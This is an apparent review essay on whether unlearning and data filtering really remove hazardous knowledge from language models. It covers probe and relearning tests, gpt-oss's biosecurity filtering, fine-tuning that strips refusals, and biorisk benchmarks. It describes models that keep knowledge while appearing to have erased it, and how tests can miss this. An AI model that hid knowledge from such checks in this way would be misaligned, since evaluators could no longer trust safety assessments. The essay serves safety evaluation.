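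Kaleem scored each tool by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in another. A score of 0.5 means the tool can't distinguish the two models. Kaleem could not separate the models with hidden facts from the never-taught ones by their answers, even after rephrasing the questions (0.51 to 0.58). The three tools could separate them (0.65 to 1.00), with relearning the weakest.

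The probe and the logit lens had an advantage here because both read activations, and the frozen layers guarantee that activations encoding the facts survive lower in the network. Their success shows that they can find knowledge hidden late in the network. Kaleem acknowledges that an unlearning method could hide knowledge in other ways.

Even asking a model questions can give wrong results because of an ordinary software error. In an earlier, unpublished version of the study, one such error shifted the positions of words in shorter prompts, which made a GPT-2 model that knew every city appear to know little more than a third of them.

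### Probes against relearning

Kaleem then applied the tools to real unlearning methods, and compared the models at the first point where they gave at most 15% of the forgotten answers without too much damage elsewhere. Gradient difference never reached that point. RMU reached it only on Qwen3, after extra training. NPO did not reach it consistently on Qwen3 until Kaleem relaxed the limit on damage. The table gives the AUROC against a never-taught model.

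| Test | Facts hidden by frozen layers | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that the probe and the relearning test give opposite results. The probe indicated that both methods had removed the facts, but the relearning test indicated that the facts were still there.

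The two tests clearly conflict for RMU, but less clearly for NPO on Qwen3, where their AUROCs are almost the same. With only 48 people, two equally ignorant models would produce values between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of comparisons, so 0.58 to 0.61 is weak evidence of a difference between the models. Kaleem's case for NPO depends more on a second scale, where 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is the model that knows the facts. On that scale, relearning puts NPO on Qwen3 at 0.70 to 0.84. But the model that knows the facts is a poor reference point for relearning, because it already answers everything and has little to gain from more training. Kaleem warns that the scale is unstable for this test.

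Where the relearning test and the linear probe really conflict, the relearning test deserves more trust. A model cannot infer one invented person's birthplace from another's, and the never-taught model had the same extra training, so the unlearned model's additional gain must come from something still in its weights. A linear probe can detect only information that is linearly encoded in the activations a prompt produces. Deeb and Roger had already pointed out that probes find little in RMU models even though carefully written prompts can draw the knowledge out. Li and colleagues' own probe of RMU did only slightly better than chance on WMDP, but this is weak evidence that the method removed anything.

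*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Its method reads a model's internal activity and finds answers that the model conceals, but for facts unlearned with RMU or NPO it finds no more than it would for facts the model never knew. The paper classes the unlearned facts as erased because no prompt recovers them, though it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, facts that fine-tuning can restore have not been removed.

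The two kinds of test can also disagree in the opposite direction. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned to generate sequences by a set of rules, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of those rules. Longer fine-tuning made the network relearn them more slowly, and the slowdown began while a linear probe could still read them almost perfectly. At the lowest level, relearning took longer than learning from scratch because the network first had to undo the suppression. As with Rosati and colleagues' converted models and *DETER*, slow relearning did not prove that the knowledge was absent.

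How far unlearning moves a model's weights may explain much of this. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, 2025) reports that accuracy on the removed data stayed at 50% in a model retrained without it but recovered in unlearned models. The similarity between a model's weights before and after unlearning predicted how easily it relearned. Kaleem suggests the same cause for how quickly NPO and RMU models relearn.

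### Answers less likely than ignorance would make them

Kaleem found one sign that appeared in every unlearned model, whichever tool had cleared it. A model that never learned where a person was born has no reason to avoid the true city in particular. The unlearned models did avoid it. The average log-probability of the true city was −9.0 nats in the never-taught GPT-2 model and between −28 and −46 in those that had unlearned it. (Spreading the probability evenly over 12 cities would give −2.5. The never-taught models presumably score lower because they confidently name the wrong city.)

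Some of this over-suppression is general damage, since the unlearned models also gave lower probabilities to the true cities of people they had never been taught about. On Qwen3, NPO lowered the log-probabilities of those cities by 10 to 15 nats, and those of the forgotten cities by a further 13 to 32 nats. With RMU, the additional drop for the forgotten cities was about 7 nats, still clearly more than chance would produce.

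A model can avoid the right answer this consistently only if it encodes which answer is right, as is also true of a model that scores far below chance. The test requires only the model's output probabilities and a reference model that was never taught the knowledge, so it takes much less compute than retraining.

A test for over-suppression is also easy to defeat. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that knew English and Korean to copy the output probabilities of a model that had never been taught Korean. It matched those probabilities almost perfectly, so it should have shown no over-suppression on the text they compared. It still relearned Korean much faster than the never-taught model. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the never-taught model's pace. The two copies behaved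 alike before this Korean training, so the difference must lie in their weights.

Kaleem's over-suppression result matches Yang and Yeung's finding that gradient ascent and NPO tended to overshoot the reference. Kaleem cites the 2.82 nats they measured in July 2026 as the same effect, but that figure reflects leftover knowledge, which is the opposite of over-suppression. Either too high or too low a probability on a forgotten answer can therefore reveal that a model has unlearned it.

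### Judging removal without a reference

A developer who could train a version of a large model without the unwanted knowledge would usually have no need for unlearning. Yang and Yeung therefore asked how much a tester can establish without such a model. They ran their experiment five times on each of nine small models, for a total of 45 cases. Their screen compares how an unlearned model handles the forgotten facts with how it handles other invented facts it was never taught. It measures both against the model as it was before it learned any of these facts. If the forgotten facts are still easier for the model than the others, it has kept some of what it was taught.

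The screen rejected the models that had learned the facts and not unlearned them in all 45 cases, and accepted the reference models that were never taught the facts in 44. Passing the screen did not establish that a model had forgotten the facts, since only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to a never-taught one. Yang and Yeung also built models that kept the knowledge intact and only subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the answers meant to be forgotten. In 12 of the 45 cases, these models passed every test based on outputs, though relearning would have revealed the remaining knowledge.

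Fixed pass marks did no better. Yang and Yeung initially required an unlearned model to keep damage within set limits, but only one of the 45 never-taught references met all the requirements. Even the models that had just learned the facts to be retained failed the retention limit in 41 cases, because they had not learned those facts well enough.

The number of test questions sets another limit, which is easy to overlook. A rank test asks whether the forgotten facts are bunched at one end when all the facts are put in order of difficulty. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts there are

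$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. With twenty unlearned models to judge in some cases, Yang and Yeung needed 1/400 before they could reject even one. A test with four comparison facts would have passed every model, however much it remembered. With sixteen there are 4,845 arrangements, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models.

The hardest problem is that a model can infer some facts it was never trained on. On TOFU, a model retrained without a group of invented authors still predicted the answers about them fairly well, because it had learned the style from its remaining training data. Its loss was 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for new questions. The screen passes a model only if forgotten facts look completely new to it, so it rejected every unlearned model. Yang and Yeung prove, under stated assumptions, that measurements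 like theirs can't identify a good unlearned model when it is unknown whether the remaining data reveal the forgotten facts. Hazardous biology is probably closer to this case than to random birthplaces, because parts of it can be predicted from ordinary biology.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, work around the missing reference by using subjects that no model can know. They measure how a model's internal activity changes when the name in a question is replaced. If the model knows the subject, these changes should point in similar directions across questions. In all ten models they tested, the changes were more consistent for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors.

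However, Harry Potter is one fictional world, while the TOFU questions are about separate people, so differences in how varied the questions were may explain some of the contrast. After unlearning, the measure's correlation with how easily the knowledge came back was only moderate, at most about 0.5 across the main set of models. Whether the relationship was positive or negative also depended on how the team tried to recover the knowledge. A tester would therefore need to know which kind of recovery to expect before judging whether a given value was safe.

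Tests can also miss a real deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, retrained 502 image models to study the effect of leaving out a particular training picture. A standard test often failed to detect the omission. For 7.8% of the pictures, it detected the omission only when it could use more of the model's internal activity. Removing one picture changes a model very little, so filtering out a whole subject should be far easier to detect.

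Their result on partial deletion is more relevant to filters. Suppose a developer is supposed to delete two records, and a tester validates the score only on models that kept both. A score that responds to just one of the records will pass this check, but a model that deleted only that record will then appear to have deleted both. A benchmark that covers only some of the topics a filter was meant to remove can make partial removal look complete in the same way.

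### Filtered models as never-taught references

These experiments are much smaller and simpler than a test of a commercial language model would be. Kaleem's models have 124 million and 596 million weights, the test covers 48 invented people, and every answer is a single word. The models also learned the facts by fine-tuning, which made facts easier to remove in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to repeating the comparison at a realistic size. Its unfiltered baseline learned the material, its circuit-broken models learned it but suppress it (benign fine-tuning brought it back), and its filtered models approximate models that were never taught it. All of these models are already public, so the filtered ones can serve as an approximate reference without the training of a true never-taught model, which Peleg and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive. How good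 the approximation is depends on how many relevant documents the filter missed.

Pretraining on filtered data doesn't teach a model to withhold facts or avoid correct answers. Anything the model learned from documents the filter missed should therefore show up in its answers like any other knowledge. Until the developer adds refusal training or circuit breaking, leftover partial knowledge is a bigger concern than hidden knowledge.

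A filtered model with partial knowledge is also a lenient standard for judging other models. Suppose a model with no knowledge of a subject would score 25% on a test, and a filtered model scores 34% because some documents got through the filter. An unlearned model that kept as much knowledge would also score 34%, and a tester who used the filtered model as the reference would conclude that unlearning had worked completely.

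Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much such leftovers matter. In their main experiment, models learned chess from records of games but received little or no training on how to reply to a check. If $f$ is the share of that training that remains, and $\tau$ measures what a model picks up about check from the rest of chess, the odds that it makes a legal reply are

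$$\frac{f + \tau}{1 + \tau}$$

times what they would be with full training. As the models improved at chess in general, $\tau$ fell from about 0.15 to 0.014. Take a filter that misses 5% of the relevant examples. Early in training, the formula gives odds a third higher than with a perfect filter. Later, they are more than four times as high. If language models follow the same pattern, the few documents a filter misses will matter more in a strong model than in a weak one.

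Marosi and Antal also found that models never taught a skill learn it quickly. When they restored the missing training, the chess models reached the required standard with less than 1% of the data needed by a model trained from scratch, or up to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps. Judged by speed alone, these models would have seemed to be hiding the skill. A relearning test therefore has to compare a model with a never-taught one of similar general ability, rather than one trained from scratch. Marosi and Antal then scrambled the rule for check so that knowing chess helped less in learning it. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule. This means much of their speed came from what they had already learned from ordinary chess.

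## From a low test score to a claim about danger

A company that wants to publish a model's weights has to judge whether the model is dangerous, and a low score on a proxy benchmark only partly answers that question. OpenAI had to make this judgment in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. It had filtered hazardous biology out of their training data, but it judged the larger model by fine-tuning it to do well in biology and then giving it tests harder than WMDP. The results are useful evidence of what the model could do, but they show very little about what the filter removed, because OpenAI published no comparison with an unfiltered baseline. The experiments that do include such a baseline used easier tests, so they are weaker evidence of what a model could do.

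### One sentence about the filter

In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI writes that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. It does not explain how those filters recognise a hazardous document, how many documents they removed or how many they missed. It also gives no scores for a model trained without the filters.

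O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in the same month that none of the companies reporting such filters, including OpenAI, had published the method, the amount of data removed or a precise measure of the effect. Goldman (2025) reports in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

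Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Halving the datasets is a much weaker measure than removing them. Many facts appear in more than one document, so a model can probably still learn most of them from the remaining half.

### Tests after fine-tuning

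Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss once its weights were public. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They made one version of the larger model that no longer refused requests, and another that they also trained to do better in biology with the help of a web browser.

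WMDP was not among the tests, because the team had used its biology and chemistry questions in the fine-tuning. The main biology tests were these:

| Test | Format | Expert score | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the stages of a biological attack | Long written answers | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
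| ProtocolQA | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short-answer questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts |

The first row shows why a low score can mislead. The released model scored zero on those questions because it always refused to answer them. After the team removed the refusals and trained the model further, it beat the experts.

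OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company also concluded that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open models. On four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as OpenAI's o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model.

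That last comparison probably overstates how capable gpt-oss is relative to rival open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This error makes the decision to release more cautious. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of open models could reach a dangerous level in small steps, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before.

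METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement. It focused particularly on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. The study's conclusions could therefore depend heavily on a single test of 108 questions, where a score near 54% has a margin of error of about nine points. An earlier version of the test had also overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI had to rerun all the models.

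METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. It later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share them. An outsider who knows all the scores therefore still can't check whether OpenAI's verdict follows from them.

### Can the filter's effect be separated out?

Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the effect of having less biology in the training data. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology once both models had stopped refusing. It did not, and they concluded that the halving had no substantial effect.

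But o4-mini is not a matched baseline for gpt-oss-120b, because the two models score alike on general tests but differ on others. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b gets 16.8% right and o4-mini 23.4%, while OpenAI reports that gpt-oss is well ahead on a test of health conversations. Differences like these, in both directions, could easily hide a filter's effect of several points.

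The comparison also concerns the halving, not the CBRN filter. Wallace and colleagues write that o4-mini's data did not go through the same halving, but they do not mention whether it went through the filter. The filter dates from GPT-4o, an earlier model, so OpenAI may well have used it for o4-mini too. If so, we can't learn anything about the filter from the comparison.

Web browsing makes the filter's effect even harder to see, because the model can look up what the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing. In cybersecurity, where the model had never refused and browsing rarely helped, fine-tuning made little difference.

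They conclude from the comparison with o4-mini that filtering brought no "easy wins" for safety, and that an attacker might not gain much, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology. The second conclusion would be more convincing if they had tried that training. They list as a limitation that putting the filtered documents back might improve the model further.

This gap affects the safety argument, because the published results are compatible with a filter that did very little and with one that removed a lot. If the filter did very little, the fine-tuned model's scores are a fair guide to what an attacker could achieve. But if it removed a lot, an attacker who restored the missing documents might get higher scores than the ones OpenAI relied on.

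An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would have helped to settle the matter. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, and the smaller one took just over a tenth of that. At an assumed $2 an hour, training a second, unfiltered version of the smaller model would have cost a little over $400,000.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. The descriptions of filtering for two open-weight language models from 2026 are vaguer than OpenAI's. NVIDIA, which hosts Google's Gemma 4, lists filtering for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions filtering "to advance safety or other objectives". Neither description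 mentions biology, so neither contains a testable claim about absent knowledge.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls the removal of dangerous knowledge through data curation "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company thinks the idea is promising for biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific protocols, conditions and results that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out on its own. But it accepts that a capable model might reconstruct some of what a filter removed, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may overlap too much to separate.

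The company based its decision to release Inkling on testing rather than on filtering. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and tested versions of the model that it had trained to comply with harmful requests. It found these versions comparable to existing open models on CBRN tasks but published no scores for them.

### What harder tests add

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. They found WMDP's questions closer to a textbook science quiz than to real work, and they consider SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) substantially more informative.

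VCT tests the ability to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Its questions often include images, and they draw on practical knowledge that the designers meant to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The best model when Ho and Berg wrote in June 2025 was o3, which scored 43.8%.

The format also makes guessing much harder than on WMDP. The version SecureBio recommends gives credit only for choosing all the correct options and none of the wrong ones. If a question has $m$ options and at least one is correct, there are $2^m - 1$ possible answers. With five options, a blind guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP. A model that identifies one correct option by its length still has to classify the other four as correct or incorrect.

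Laboratory-protocol questions test a different skill. ProtocolQA puts errors into published protocols, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. Ho and Berg doubt that such artificial errors resemble real ones, and they point out that a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench partly to avoid this. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used and that were not available online, and added three questions to each. Twelve experts then answered one question per protocol. But with only 52 questions, a score near the expert threshold has a margin of error of about 13 points.

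OpenAI still uses tests of this kind. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology test in which several options can be correct.

Comparisons with experts depend heavily on the version of a test. The gpt-oss model card gives a human average of 40% on a set of 350 virology questions, and every model it lists scored higher. Wallace and colleagues describe VCT, where the human average is about 22%, as an updated version of the same test. A model that scored 30% on both would be below the human average on the first version and above it on the updated one.

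The strongest models now outscore experts on many of these tests. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded all the expert scores on the question-and-answer tests, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio had access to a version without biological safeguards, so it could measure ability without interference from refusals.

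These tests are better guides to danger than WMDP, but they are worse at detecting absent knowledge. Fixing a failed experiment requires reasoning about possible causes as well as knowing facts. Most of those facts are ordinary laboratory science, which a filter aimed at weapons should not remove. A filtered model could therefore do as well as its baseline on ProtocolQA even if the filter had worked perfectly.

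### Low scores, high scores and trials with novices

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the benchmarks leave out much of what real work involves.

Filtering produces low scores, but a low score from a filtered model is less reassuring than the same score from an unfiltered one, because a filter can remove the tested topics and leave related ones intact.

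To find out whether a model helps people, researchers have to test people. In an uplift trial, one group works with the model and another with only the internet, and the uplift is the difference between their scores. In Anthropic's weapons-planning uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, the group with only the internet scored 25%.

Ho and Berg had trouble making sense of the threshold for significant additional risk, which was a fivefold improvement, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. The two figures agree if raw uplift is the share of the assisted group's score that comes from the model:

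$$\frac{s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{internet}}}{s_{\text{model}}} = \frac{5 - 1}{5} = 0.8.$$

But a fivefold improvement on 25% would be 125%, so no model could have reached the threshold if the highest possible score was 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores or the marking scheme, so readers can't tell whether this was a problem.

The trial was also text-based, like Meta's earlier trial with Llama 3. A written plan can't show whether its author could carry out the laboratory work. Ho and Berg therefore think that answering the most sceptical experts will probably require trials in real laboratories. Even those would overestimate the danger if they gave participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, and underestimate it if they ended long before a determined attacker would give up.

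### Filtered models and harder tests

Gpt-oss is the clearest case of a filtered language model being given the harder tests. Wallace and colleagues tested it on 101 VCT questions that needed no images and on the protocol questions, but they had no matching unfiltered model to compare it with. Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment and *Deep Ignorance* included matching unfiltered models, but measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP and closely related questions. Neither included VCT or a trial with novices.

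The unfiltered baseline in *Deep Ignorance* got only about half of WMDP's biology questions right. On a test where virologists average 22%, both it and the filtered models would probably score close to zero, leaving no gap to measure. A useful comparison would need two much stronger models that differ only in the filter, and the companies that could afford to train them have not published such a comparison.

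A trial with novices would be even harder to interpret. Each participant would have to use the filtered model, its baseline or neither. If participants could also search the web, they might find the missing facts themselves. Finding no difference between the groups could then mean either that the filter had removed nothing or that the knowledge it removed was easy to replace.

### Public statements and published results

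Descriptions of filtering for a general audience tend to drop the word "proxy". For example, the University of Oxford announced *Deep Ignorance* under the headline "Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks", but the study did not ask any model to perform a dangerous task.

| Public statement | Published result |
|---|---|
| The filter removed "only the relevant materials" (University of Oxford) | It also removed a report on a basketball tournament and a question about programming |
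| The filtered models were "less able to produce harmful information" (Goldman) | They were worse at choosing the right answer from a list and at giving it the highest probability |
| OpenAI filtered the data "to improve the safety of the model" (OpenAI) | OpenAI published no measurement of the filter's effect |
| Filtering cut accuracy by 33% relative to chance (Chen and colleagues) | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% |
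| Filtering "reduces performance on harmful-capability evaluations" (Thinking Machines) | This matches the results of both studies that the company cites |

In the Oxford announcement, co-author Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This is defensible as a loose description of the model before any fine-tuning, but not afterwards, because training on biology papers raised its scores.

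The same institute was more careful in October 2026, when it described filtering in protein models as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Those were different models, but the distinction between removing knowledge and keeping it out also applies to *Deep Ignorance*.

There is a reasonable case for reading the results more generously. Anyone who rejects proxies has to rely on private tests and thresholds, like the ones OpenAI would not share with METR. The models and benchmark in *Deep Ignorance* are public, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test.

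The matched baseline also makes the filter by far the most likely reason for the gap in scores. The filter may even have removed more hazardous knowledge than proxy knowledge, because a detailed account of dangerous work would usually contain more of the technical terms on the filter's list than a harmless paper on a neighbouring topic.

That last argument is plausible, but a practical account in plain language might use none of the terms. A developer could check this by testing both models on a private set of more sensitive questions, as Li and colleagues did for unlearning, and then publish only the two scores.
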